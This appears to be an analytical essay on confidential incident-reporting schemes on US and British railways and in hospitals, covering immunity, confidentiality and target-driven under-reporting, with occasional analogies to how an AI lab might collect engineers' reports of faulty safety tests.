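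The remaining risk was small, at least for the written portfolio. Bradshaw knew of no case where anyone had obtained an e-portfolio by court order, and said that doctors' reflections had only ever caused them trouble by being inadequate. But the fear persisted after the corrections. Years later, an international graduate training as a GP said in *'I feel many of my reflections are forced'* that "the GMC keeps saying it's not related", but that the case had hit "really, really, really hard". People who already expect harsher treatment have more reason to doubt a reassurance, and four of the seven South Yorkshire trainees had also qualified abroad and identified closely with Bawa-Garba, who was born in Nigeria.

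An AI lab could keep a promise not to use an engineer's admissions in a performance review, but it could not guarantee that a court would never ask for them. If the lab blurred this distinction and a court later obtained one conversation, its staff would probably stop believing the promise about performance reviews too.

### Teachers who both coach and judge

Some people who both coach and assess students see no conflict between the two roles. In *Multiple‐role mentoring*, some mentors of medical students said that assessing a student helped them to coach, because mentor and student could look at the weak results together. This is the mentors' opinion, and the example of the physiotherapy students suggests that the people being assessed can see it quite differently.

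Peer assistance and review, used in some American school districts, is a harder case for anyone who favours separation because the same person helps teachers and evaluates them. It began in Toledo, Ohio, in 1981, and Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted it about twenty years later. An experienced teacher leaves the classroom for a few years to become a consulting teacher, who coaches new teachers and struggling veterans and also reports on them to a panel of teachers and administrators. The panel recommends whether the district should keep or dismiss them. Supporters credit these schemes with helping beginners and removing weak teachers whom principals had let through. These results do not show whether teachers are less open with a consulting teacher than they would be with a mentor who had no say in their future.

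Combining the roles could work in a school for several reasons. The consulting teacher is a fellow teacher who knows the work, which is what the emergency residents wanted from their coaches. A panel makes the recommendation, so one person's dislike is less likely to end a career. The union helps run the scheme, which gives teachers some reason to think it fair. Most importantly, a consulting teacher can watch a lesson go wrong, so the role doesn't depend much on teachers admitting mistakes. An engineer, by contrast, may skip a network check without anyone seeing.

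## Confidential reporting of close calls on US railroads

Train crews make many of their mistakes where no manager can see them. A crew might drive through a switch set for the other track and damage it. If nobody repairs the switch, the next train may derail there. Workers at one American railroad told researchers that crews used to try to repair damaged switches themselves instead of reporting them, and sometimes did it incorrectly.

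Crews had good reason not to report close calls. Railroads usually disciplined workers who broke safety rules, and federal regulations require that drivers who break certain rules lose their certificate to operate a train. Since 1908, injured railroad workers have also had to prove that the company was negligent to get compensation, and the amount depends on how much of the blame falls on each side. The worker and the company therefore both have a financial reason to blame each other instead of finding out what happened.

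By 2002 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, had seen no major improvement in accidents caused by human error for a decade. Its accident records showed what had gone wrong but not why. It responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which started at its first railroad in 2007. An outside body receives the reports and withholds the names, the railroad agrees not to punish certain errors, and a joint team, not the worker's own supervisor, looks for the causes. This separates help from evaluation more thoroughly than any of the appraisal or teaching schemes did. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed the first four railroads to join for about five years each.

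### From the report to the repair

The design comes from aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports and get some protection from discipline in return. Its staff analyse the reports, publish them without names and warn the industry about hazards. NASA says it has received more than two million aviation reports, and more than 30,000 railroad reports since those began in 2011.

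The FRA pays for C3RS but does not receive the reports, because it enforces the rules that many reporters admit to breaking. NASA receives them instead, and describes itself as an "honest broker" with no regulatory or enforcement interest. At the first three pilot railroads, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, another federal agency, received the reports under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. The Bureau kept the original reports, whereas NASA destroys them after removing the identifying details.

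A worker who causes or sees a close call fills in a form online or on paper. A NASA analyst checks whether anyone else has reported the same event and, if the report lacks detail, phones the worker. The analyst then writes a version without identifying details and sends it to a peer review team at the railroad. The team members are union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector, and they may not discuss the details outside the team. They ask a chain of "why" questions, which should take them beyond the crew's mistake to causes such as fatigue, production pressure or a badly written rule. Then they recommend changes. The team can make small changes itself, but expensive ones usually go to a group of senior managers. The railroad is supposed to check whether each change worked and tell the workforce about it.

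Many of the changes are simple. Three of the pilot railroads redesigned the bulletins that list speed restrictions because crews found them hard to read. One fitted a clip in the cab to keep the paperwork in the driver's sight, and another moved a dumpster because a truck had been blocking the track.

Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, sorted 232 such changes by type. Only 15.5% altered equipment or physical design. Another 43.5% altered procedures, training or supervision, 27.2% were signs, job aids and other communications, and 13.8% told people to behave differently. Administrative changes are often quicker and easier to make, but the review teams' lack of money and authority probably also helps explain why so few changes were physical. Senior managers often want evidence of a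 trend, a budget and a timetable before they approve an expensive change. Most team members are craft workers with little time for C3RS and no training in preparing these.

Protecting the reporter also takes time. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a recent event, and processing can take up to 90 days. The review team may not meet for some weeks after that. When an analyst thinks a hazard is urgent, NASA can warn the railroad within about five days. A lab would need an even faster route for some reports. If an engineer discovered a week before a model's release that its safety tests were faulty, a report held for 30 days would arrive too late to inform the release decision.

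### What the immunity covers

For some events, withholding the name is enough to protect the reporter. If a driver briefly exceeds a speed limit and nobody else notices, the railroad learns about it from a report with no name on it and cannot tell whom to punish.

A damaged switch is different because management has to hear about it at once. Most of the pilot programs therefore had a rule for "known" events, which the worker also reports directly to the railroad. If the event caused no injury and cost less than the federal reporting threshold ($9,200 in 2010), the worker could avoid discipline by promptly telling a manager and also sending in a C3RS report. The manager knows who damaged the switch, so the worker's only protection is the promise of immunity.

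That promise has many limits. Each railroad's agreement with its unions and the FRA lists the events it covers. Most current agreements require the report within 48 hours or three business days, and some limit how often one person can receive immunity. The railroads also could not grant immunity on their own. The FRA had to waive some of its rules, because a railroad that failed to discipline a driver for certain violations would otherwise have faced a fine. The unions, the railroads and the FRA took two years to negotiate the model agreement.

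According to Multer and colleagues, some workers have reported an event they believed the agreement covered, then faced discipline when the review team decided that it did not. Such cases lead to fewer and vaguer reports. Technology has made it harder to judge what is covered. Railroads have installed positive train control, a system that can slow or stop a train automatically, and it lets managers detect speeding that they would previously have missed. The agreements had to change to account for the many events that managers now knew about. A lab whose systems record who launched each test would be in a similar position. Hiding the engineer's name would achieve little for many mistakes, and the engineer would have to rely on the lab's promise about how it will use the information.

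At three of the pilot sites, review teams analysed 1,630 reports. In 910 of them (56%), the railroad did not know who the reporter was. Ranney and colleagues conclude that the railroads would not otherwise have heard of these events. That may slightly overstate the number, since managers sometimes learn of events in other ways. But the other 720 reports may include many that workers would not have made without the immunity. At one railroad, the company's own count of run-through switches and similar incidents rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month during the pilot, and interviewees attributed the rise partly to C3RS.

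Ranney and colleagues recognised that immunity might also make people careless. They looked for a rise in accidents and found that derailments did not increase at any of the four sites.

### Did the pilots reduce accidents?

The FRA spent several years recruiting railroads. Four agreed to take part and three others did not. The participants were parts of two freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railroads, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. When each joined, between about 350 and 2,500 of its workers could report close calls. Because the railroads wanted their results kept confidential, Ranney and colleagues call them Sites 1 to 4, numbered in a different order from the one in which they joined.

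The evaluation was quasi-experimental, which means that nobody assigned railroads to C3RS at random. The researchers compared each site's accidents before and after C3RS began or took effect and, where they could get the data, compared the change with that in a similar area without C3RS. They also interviewed people and surveyed the workforce. The main results were as follows:

| Site | Reports per 100 eligible workers a month | Change in derailments | Change in comparison area | After the pilot |
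|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | −41% (human error only) | +9% (not significant) | Left |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | −30% (in months of high use) | No data | Stayed |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | −20% (not significant) | No data | Stayed |
| 4 | 3.10 | −32% | −40% | Left |

Ranney and colleagues counted the first three sites as successes and Site 4 as a failure, although derailments fell more at Site 4 than at Sites 2 or 3. They did not credit C3RS with the drop at Site 4 because derailments had fallen even further, from 391 to 234 a year, in the parts of the region that C3RS did not cover. Without that comparison, Site 4 would have looked like another success. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison area, so their improvements might also have happened without C3RS.

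Site 1 provides the best evidence that C3RS reduced accidents. Its rate of derailments from human error fell from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved, while the rate at a comparison location on the same railroad rose from 2.15 to 2.35. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison location's rate, so it had more room to improve, and part of the fall may have been a return to normal after some bad years. Another large safety programme began during the pilot, at about the time reporting at Site 1 slowed. The researchers had rejected another possible comparison location because it had its own safety programme, but they could not remove the same problem from Site 1.

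The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) had earlier reported that one pilot site moved 31% more cars between incidents after the changes began (p = 0.055, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). Two comparison sites showed no significant change. As further support, the FRA cited a decline in derailments as a share of the close calls that workers reported, but this is weak support because the share would also shrink if crews became less willing to report derailments.

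C3RS could plausibly have prevented derailments at Site 2. Interviewees said that once crews had immunity, they told managers about damaged switches straight away, and managers had them repaired before the next train came through. The review team also tried to stop crews from running through switches, but was unsure whether this had worked, because it kept happening. If the interviewees are right, the gain came mainly from people admitting mistakes openly to management.

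The numbers for Site 2 are less convincing. The researchers compared months in which workers sent in at least one report of a run-through switch with months in which they sent none. The months without reports were nearly four years before C3RS began and seven scattered months during it. Derailments caused by damaged switches averaged 0.56 a month in the months with reports and 0.80 in those without. These rates imply only about 25 and 43 derailments, and a plain comparison would not be statistically significant. The result became significant (p = 0.02) after the researchers adjusted for unusually snowy winters during the pilot, using a model that makes the strong assumption that derailments rise in proportion to snowfall.

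The pattern of injuries at Site 2 was more persuasive. Injuries averaged 7.60 a month while the review team was busy, 18% below the 9.29 a month in the other periods. Then many of the team's members left at once, and for more than a year the team made few changes that could have affected injuries, which went back to their old level. A general trend towards safer railroads would not explain why the improvement disappeared. However, the researchers chose the busy and slack periods with the help of the review team, which had an interest in the result. And because it was the repair work that had stopped, the pattern is evidence for acting on reports, but little evidence about whether confidentiality matters.

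At Site 3, yard derailments fell from 3.2 to 2.6 a month, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Workers there could not report minor derailments to C3RS, though some of the changes the railroad made could have prevented them. Disciplinary hearings fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month, saving the railroad an estimated $890,000. This helped both the railroad and its workers, but immunity cancels hearings whether or not anyone works more safely. The researchers refused to use the number of drivers who lost their certificates as a measure of speeding, because immunity would reduce that number automatically.

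The railroads had also volunteered, and the FRA had looked for ones with enough trust between management and labour to start negotiating. The Volpe Center, the government research centre that evaluated the pilots, had also helped set them up, although it used separate teams and had an outside statistician check the analysis. C3RS probably reduced accidents at Site 1 and perhaps at Site 2. Derailments fell by 20 to 41% at three railroads, but C3RS may have caused only part of that drop.

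The surveys show a clearer change in attitudes. At Sites 1 and 2, the share of workers willing to submit a C3RS report rose from about half to 83%. Workers at all four sites came to see their supervisors as fairer, even at Site 4, where accidents did not fall any faster than elsewhere. The average score for supervisors' fairness rose from 2.7 to 3.2 at Site 4 and from 2.4 to 2.8 at Site 1.

### Many reports and no safety gain at Site 4

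Site 4 was the most successful pilot measured by the number of reports, with 3.1 a month for every 100 eligible workers, over three times the rate at any other site. But the reports often contained too little detail for the review team to work out what had caused the event. Ranney and colleagues also rated Site 4 as the worst run of the four pilots.

Some workers there treated C3RS as a "get out of jail free" card. The simple model of the decision to report left out immunity, which benefits workers even if the railroad never repairs anything. A driver who expects a manager to discover a mistake will therefore file a report to escape discipline, and one vague sentence may be enough. Immunity brings in frank accounts of problems such as a damaged switch, but it can also bring in many reports from people who have no interest in explaining what happened.

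The review team wanted fuller information, and one proposal was to give immunity only to crew members who sent in their own reports, so that one person's report would no longer protect the whole crew. The national unions worried about requiring everyone to report, and the negotiations failed.

The other sites also offered immunity, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Their reports were also often thin at first, but interviewees there said they became more detailed as trust grew. At Site 4, management introduced a harsher discipline system while C3RS was running, which gave workers a conflicting message. The scheme lost its senior sponsor, and the first group of managers responsible for approving changes did not do its job properly. The union members of the review team left management to carry out the changes, and few were made.

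Most damagingly, management and workers disagreed several times over whether the immunity covered an event, and in those disputes the reporters were punished. Workers then put even less detail into their reports. That made it harder for the review team to find causes and recommend useful changes, which gave workers less reason to write careful reports.

None of this showed in the number of reports, which stayed roughly constant throughout the pilot while the share of workers who said they were willing to report fell from 82% to 62%. Of those who were unwilling at the end, 55% said reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% thought nothing would change. Fear was not the most common main reason among the nurses Tang and colleagues surveyed either. People who needed immunity may have kept reporting while others gave up on the scheme.

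Ranney and colleagues rated the outside body's work as the best part of the pilot at Site 4, and they found that it had kept reporters' names confidential. The failure happened inside the railroad, where managers punished people who thought they had immunity and did little with the reports. A lab could hire an excellent outside organisation to receive its engineers' reports and still fail in the same way.

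This is only one site, and the researchers judged how well it was run already knowing its results, which makes it easier to see a neat chain of causes. Nobody independently counted close calls at any of the pilots, so the share that was reported is unknown, and some of Site 4's extra reports may reflect extra mistakes. Still, Site 4 shows that a large number of reports does not prove that a scheme is working.

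Site 4 left C3RS when its pilot ended. Site 1 left a few years after its pilot ended, although its managers considered the pilot a success. NASA was replacing the Bureau as the recipient of reports, and the FRA wanted participating railroads to contribute to a shared database of reports with the names removed. Site 1 feared that the public would be able to tell which railroad the reports came from, so third-party intake can worry an employer even if it reassures workers.

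### The scheme since 2019

C3RS kept growing after the pilots, mostly among passenger railroads and small ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 23 participating railroads in August 2022. It also found that the FRA and NASA were not following leading practice in how they shared safety information with the industry.

Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020. Multer and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, when railroads ran fewer trains and many people who understood the scheme retired or were furloughed. In May 2024 reports were still below their 2018 peak, even though more railroads had joined. Multer and colleagues still take the long-term rise in reports as a sign of success, but Site 4 gives some reason to doubt that interpretation.

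Researchers could not find a consistent effect of C3RS on accidents. In some years, railroads in C3RS had fewer accidents per million train-miles than railroads outside it, but not in others, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of C3RS from the effects of other things the railroads were doing. Most of the railroads studied kept no systematic record of whether their changes had worked. Seventeen years after the first pilot began, there was still no good estimate of how many accidents C3RS prevents.

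Reports with too little detail also remained a problem. CIRAS in Britain refuses anonymous reports so that it can ask reporters for more detail, but NASA often loses this advantage because only about 50 to 60% of reporters respond when it tries to contact them. Review teams suggested that some workers don't trust the process and others don't answer calls from unknown numbers.

At very small railroads, managers can often guess from the time of day or the type of job who wrote a report. NASA can remove more details, but then the review team has less information. The FRA has begun testing review teams of people from outside the railroad.

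Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area, has instead brought reporters closer to the people who review their reports. When the railroad already knows who was involved in an event, its review team may invite that person to a confidential interview. Managers stay in the room, but union members ask the questions. The manager who introduced the interviews said they had turned what might have been "a one sentence report" into a full risk analysis. That manager was judging his or her own idea, but the account fits the experience of the emergency medicine residents who wanted coaches they had worked with. Once immunity has removed the risk of punishment, some people may explain a mistake better to colleagues who know the job than to a stranger on the phone.

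The largest freight railroads, known as Class I railroads, all agreed to join C3RS in March 2023. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes one railroad's pilot with drivers and conductors at three terminals. The pilot avoided several of Site 4's mistakes. The railroad's safety department took an active part, and the review teams replaced a member who had lost interest. Workers had formal promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline, but many apparently still distrusted these promises, and their reports often lacked detail.

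Each terminal had its own review team, whose local knowledge helped it make sense of even the vaguer reports. But the teams seldom considered whether other terminals had the same problems. One team replaced outdated terminology at its own terminal but not elsewhere, even though its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem.

The evidence of distrust is mostly second-hand, because the evaluators talked to the review teams, safety managers and FRA inspectors but did not survey the crews. They also collected it during the first nine months, when few workers could have seen the promises tested. Many workers may not have known what the promises were, because the railroad introduced the scheme over two days where crews reported for work, and anyone who was absent missed it.

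The pilot's planned length may have added to the suspicion. It was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers could reasonably expect this one to end too. The railroad later extended the pilot to about 18 months. At Site 3, workers sent in 39% more reports per head after roughly the first year than during it, so a 12-month pilot there would have ended before this increase.

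## Confidential reporting and injury targets on British railways

British railways had a confidential reporting service, CIRAS, eleven years before the first American railroad joined C3RS. CIRAS began after a 1994 crash at Greenock in Scotland. The train operator ScotRail commissioned a report, which linked many incidents to human error, and then paid psychologists at the University of Strathclyde to study the problem. Staff were reluctant to put safety problems on record because the railways had linked such reports to disciplinary procedures, according to the journalist Olga Wojtas.

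The psychologists started CIRAS in 1996. According to Times Higher Education, they kept the database on a computer with no network connection and locked the data in a safe each night. They replaced place names with codes that only two researchers knew, because on a quiet line the location could identify the driver. John Davies, who led the work, said the data went back to management "in such a way that no disciplinary action is possible".

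In October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. All mainline rail companies then had to join CIRAS, a confidential reporting scheme, which went national in 2000. Morse writes in *25 years on the birth of a nationwide CIRAS* that the railways' existing reports attributed 85% of passed red signals to driver error. Many drivers seem to have accepted the blame just to end the investigation sooner, and their admissions could hide other causes, such as a badly placed signal.

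### How CIRAS protects people

CIRAS is now a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Member employers fund it through an annual levy based on their turnover. Almost 2,000 companies belong, including bus, tram and port operators.

A CIRAS analyst interviews the worker and writes a report for the company. The analyst leaves out job titles and names a location only if enough people work there. If the worker has already raised the matter elsewhere, CIRAS asks how they put it and words the new report differently. A representative at the company, usually from its health and safety department, investigates or finds someone who can. The analyst passes the company's reply to the worker, who can challenge it. According to CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016), the process usually takes two to three months. CIRAS deletes the worker's details six months after the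 case closes. Workers have to report urgent dangers through the company's own channels, and CIRAS has no power to investigate or to make a company change anything.

CIRAS does not appear to offer immunity from discipline. Its 2003 operating principles, the handbook and its current FAQ all promise confidentiality, but none mentions immunity. C3RS offers both for the events its agreements cover. With CIRAS, a worker's protection from discipline depends on the employer not finding out who reported. If a manager already knows that a driver passed a red signal, the driver gains no protection by telling CIRAS.

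Confidentiality also covers everyone else involved, so CIRAS sends people with a concern about one individual to a whistleblowing service or another channel inside the company. This rules out many complaints about the competence of a colleague or superior. The employees interviewed by Milliken and colleagues avoided that topic more often than any other.

### What companies learn from it

*Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the UK Rail Industry* (2003), a paper by CIRAS's steering committee, counted over 2,500 reports in just over three years, when about 77,000 staff had enrolled. That is roughly one report a year for every 100 people, compared with about five at the C3RS pilot site with the lowest rate. Immunity probably explains part of the gap, but the two schemes also collect different kinds of reports. C3RS asks for close calls, while many people go to CIRAS after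 first raising a problem with their employer.

The most recent figures on results cover 2008 to 2012, when CIRAS received 2,228 reports. About a third contained important safety information that was new to the company, and 45% led to tangible improvements. These figures come from *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting and analysis system*, which Strathclyde wrote to show the impact of its own research. They don't show how many of the improvements would have happened anyway.

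If only a third of reports held important news, many people must have been using CIRAS to get an answer rather than to reveal a secret. CIRAS's later *Periodic insights 23 24* supports this, giving dissatisfaction with the company's internal response as the main reason people used the service, ahead of their views of the internal channels. The handbook also mentions fear of losing a job or being called a troublemaker. Trade unions supported CIRAS partly because an employer has to respond to its reports. CIRAS may therefore help people who expect their employer to ignore them as much as it helps people who are afraid to speak up.

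CIRAS shares its detailed figures only with members, who asked in *Our members survey* to see more of the data. CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25 26* shows that train crew were the largest group of reporters in 2025/26 and raised considerably more concerns than before. The increase could mean that train crew trust CIRAS more or that conditions on trains have worsened.

A market research company independently reviewed CIRAS in its early years, based on over 70 interviews. Staff never doubted the scheme's confidentiality, and they thought it useful for shaming some companies into action. They were less sure that it led to acceptable replies or real improvements. Interviews like these can show whether people trust a scheme, but not whether it makes trains safer. The steering committee accepted that nobody could ever prove that CIRAS had prevented an accident.

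### The missing injuries

Over the same years, hundreds of injuries to track workers seem to have vanished from the records of Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure. British regulations known as RIDDOR require employers to report major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which keep someone from their full normal duties for more than three days. In April 2010 the rail regulator questioned why Network Rail was reporting so few lost-time injuries compared with major ones. Network Rail's corrected figures for its staff and contractors were as follows:

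| Year | Major injuries | Lost-time injuries | Lost-time injuries per major injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 101 | 278 | 2.8 |
| 2006/07 | 91 | 230 | 2.5 |
| 2007/08 | 105 | 189 | 1.8 |
| 2008/09 | 130 | 198 | 1.5 |
| 2009/10 | 96 | 145 | 1.5 |

Lost-time injuries fell by almost half while major injuries barely changed. A broken leg is much harder to hide than a strained back.

RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated the number missing with a simple calculation:

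missing injuries = expected ratio × major injuries − reported lost-time injuries.

RSSB assumed an expected ratio between 2.7 and 3 and concluded that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in maintenance and infrastructure projects had gone unreported over the five years, or 37 to 42% of the total in those projects. It put the unreported share for the whole company at 27 to 34%.

The estimate of unreported injuries depends heavily on the assumed ratio. Across the company, a ratio of 3 implies 1,569 lost-time injuries, against the 1,040 in the table. A ratio of 2, the construction industry's reported ratio, implies 1,046, so almost none would be missing. RSSB had reason to use 3, since construction firms probably under-report too and Network Rail's own ratio had once been about 3. In infrastructure projects, where the ratio fell to 0.6, injuries would be missing under either assumption.

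Better evidence came in 2010, when Network Rail reminded its staff and contractors what the law required them to report. Over the next six four-week reporting periods, they reported 82 lost-time injuries, up from 32 in the same periods a year earlier, although the total number of minor injuries fell slightly, from 835 to 801. Managers had probably been logging many of the unreported lost-time injuries as less serious ones.

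Some of the under-reporting was accidental, because many managers did not realise that an injury still counted if the person came back on light duties. But RSSB judged that most of it was deliberate, based on 81 interviews and 36 useful contacts through a confidential line. It did not claim that these people were a representative sample. Some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the confidential line from their staff.

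### How a safety figure became a judgment of people

Network Rail tracked safety with an accident frequency rate, the number of reportable injuries and deaths over 12 months for every 100,000 hours worked. The rate was a reasonable description of the whole company, though it counted a death the same as a sprain. In 2004 Network Rail began setting targets for the rate, and it lowered them each year without a set way of checking whether they were realistic.

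Network Rail also used the rate to judge contractors. In 2006 it suspended the construction company Carillion from bidding for new work over safety concerns, including its rate. Other contractors concluded that they could lose contracts if their rate was high, and some believed that Network Rail had punished Carillion partly for reporting honestly. A small firm might have one or two reportable injuries a year, so a single report could push it over its target. Some firms adopted an unwritten policy of not reporting such injuries.

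Network Rail's own maintenance teams came under similar pressure. From 2006 they could earn certificates for 100, 200 and 300 days without a reportable injury, and a fleece and a mug for 365. Notice boards listed each section manager's record by name. In October 2007 the maintenance director added a league table of the 40 local units. In 2009/10 a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but could regain most or all of them by investigating the injury well. An average-sized unit lost another 4,300 points if it also lost its 365-day certificate because of the injury.

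The timing fits this explanation. In infrastructure projects, where contractors did most of the work, the ratio of lost-time to major injuries was already down to 1.2 in 2005/06. In maintenance it was still 3.6 in 2006/07, then fell to 2.9, 2.3 and 1.5 over the next three years.

The league table put more pressure on people than the injury measures' small effect on rankings justified. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without those measures, no unit moved more than nine places. Frontline staff wrongly thought that reported accidents mattered most to a unit's position, but they said the table would not stop them reporting. Their managers felt more pressure. Units in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the director, and a section manager whose team had a reportable injury had to travel to London to see him. The meetings were apparently group discussions of safety, but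 managers expected a reprimand.

Some managers passed the pressure on to their staff. Callers to the confidential line described people losing overtime or getting bad shifts after reporting an accident. Staff noticed that some senior managers used to ask "How's the guy?" after an accident, but now asked how long he was likely to be off. Some injured workers received money to return on light duties, and others struggled on at work with help from colleagues. Contract workers without guaranteed hours had even more to lose, because after an accident they could go up to ten days without pay while they waited for drugs test results.

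Directors then saw the accident rate fall and credited their own measures, such as better gloves and a ban on stripping cables with certain knives. These measures could plausibly have prevented minor injuries, so the false improvement was easy to believe. The regulator mentioned the falling ratio in papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 but did not ask for an analysis until 2010.

Bonuses seem to have mattered less. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reported that the Unite union had criticised Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses that depended partly on safety. RSSB found no direct link between the accident rate and anyone's bonus at Network Rail, and did not think the indirect links had been a significant cause. That conclusion is more convincing for directors than for contractors, because RSSB did not examine the full range of contractors' schemes, and at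 one firm a single reportable injury reduced the company bonus by 10 to 15%. RSSB still recommended removing the links.

### Why confidentiality was not enough

CIRAS was open to railway workers throughout these years, but hiding a reporter's name could not have solved this problem, because a unit lost its certificate when an injury entered the records, no matter who reported it. Immunity for the injured worker would not have been enough either, because the manager would still have dropped down the league table and the contractor would still have feared for its next bid. A worker could have told CIRAS that managers were discouraging reports, but the company that benefited from the lower injury figures would have written the reply.

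RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring the accident rate but stop using it as a target, and remove it from bonus schemes and personal objectives. By then Network Rail had already taken injuries and certificates out of the league table, which now rewarded only safety activities. The league table change came in the same year as the reminder about the law, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery in reporting.

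A company that gives up the target still needs some way to spot a dangerous contractor. RSSB suggested minimum safety standards based on the same injury figures, with allowance for chance variation in small firms. A firm close to the minimum would still have a reason to hide an injury. Rewarding activities instead of low injury counts tempts people to inflate their activity counts. One maintenance unit reportedly collected discarded hypodermic needles and claimed points for each one as a separate hazard removed.

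An AI lab could create the same problem by ranking teams on how few faulty test environments they had. An engineer who reported a fault would then hurt the whole team's standing, even if the report was completely confidential. The team's manager would also have a reason to record a serious fault as a minor one.

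## Incident reporting in hospitals

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found that those whose staff rated their nurse manager most highly tended to have the most recorded drug errors. She had expected units with good leadership and good working relationships to make fewer errors. Ranking the units by recorded errors might therefore have put some of the best-led ones at the bottom.

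### Eight units in two hospitals

The study used a random selection of units from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across units. Edmondson separately surveyed the units' nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 (55%) replied. A unit's error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well its nurse manager coached the staff and 0.76 with how well the staff thought their unit performed. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly.

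Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report their errors. The best evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that also turned up in the charts had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had made many more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. Drug-related harm that involved no mistake was unrelated to leadership, so these units probably didn't just have sicker patients. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly their staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, that ranking closely matched the error rates.

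Eight is a tiny sample, and one unusual unit could change any of these correlations considerably. The survey questions that asked most directly about reporting also gave weaker results. A score for willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, and disagreement with the statement "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you" had one of 0.44. Neither was significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected, so she could not say whether the well-led units were safer. But her results are a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a sign of danger. English regulators have nevertheless used hospitals' incident reports to assess their safety, according to Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

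Nurse managers usually appraise the nurses they lead, so the open units seem to have achieved their openness without separating help from evaluation. The manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse who felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson told the magazine that such differences appear between units of the same hospital. A hospital-wide rule protecting reports would cover all of these nurses equally, but the ones who felt on trial would probably trust it least, even though they would need it most.

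### What four legal protections cover

Hospital staff have reason to fear patients and licensing bodies as well as their manager, because a patient can sue them and a licensing body can end their career. A hospital cannot promise to prevent either, so governments have tried to protect reports by law.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations. These are government-approved public or private bodies that analyse reports from many hospitals and recommend improvements. Anything a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it becomes privileged, which means courts cannot normally demand it or admit it as evidence, and state licensing boards cannot use it to discipline anyone. The privilege also covers the organisation's own analysis, but not the patient's medical record or anything else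 the hospital keeps separately. Sending in a copy of such a document does not make the original privileged. A judge can release privileged material for a criminal trial after reviewing it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The privilege protects the hospital from outsiders more than it protects a nurse from the hospital. Staff can report directly to a patient safety organisation, but if they report through the hospital, the privilege does not hide their names from their managers. The act forbids a hospital to dismiss people, or deny them a promotion or benefit, for reporting in good faith, and they can sue to get their jobs back. But the hospital may still be free to punish the error itself. The act's list of forbidden penalties includes bad evaluations connected with licences and credentials, but does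 not mention ordinary performance reviews. An AI lab covered by a similar law could investigate its failures without creating evidence for a lawsuit, but its engineers could still be reporting those failures to the people who judge them.

Denmark's law, in force since January 2004, gives individual staff more protection. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) describes the law from the perspective of the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had campaigned for it. Hospital staff must report adverse events and close calls, the regions that own the hospitals must act on the reports, and a national board must spread the lessons. Under a clause quoted by the Health Foundation, a British charity, reporting may not lead to disciplinary investigations or measures by the employer, action by the national supervisory authority, or criminal penalties. According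 to slides on the Danish rules from Slovenia's Ministry of Health, nobody may disclose the reporter's identity.

A Danish nurse who reports an event can still face discipline for it if it comes to light in another way, such as a patient's complaint. The complaints and disciplinary authorities cannot see the reports and must build their case from other evidence. The system therefore keeps reports from being used for discipline, but it does little to keep them from the people who evaluate staff. The head of the ward typically helps to analyse the reports, so a nurse who signs one may be describing a mistake to her own boss.

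The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, tried organisational separation by hiring NASA to run a reporting scheme modelled on NASA's aviation scheme. The VA's 2005 report form asks for a name and telephone number on a strip at the top. A NASA analyst can ring the reporter with questions, then posts the strip back and keeps no record of the name. Federal law makes the information confidential. The form excludes crimes, deliberately unsafe acts and suspected abuse of patients.

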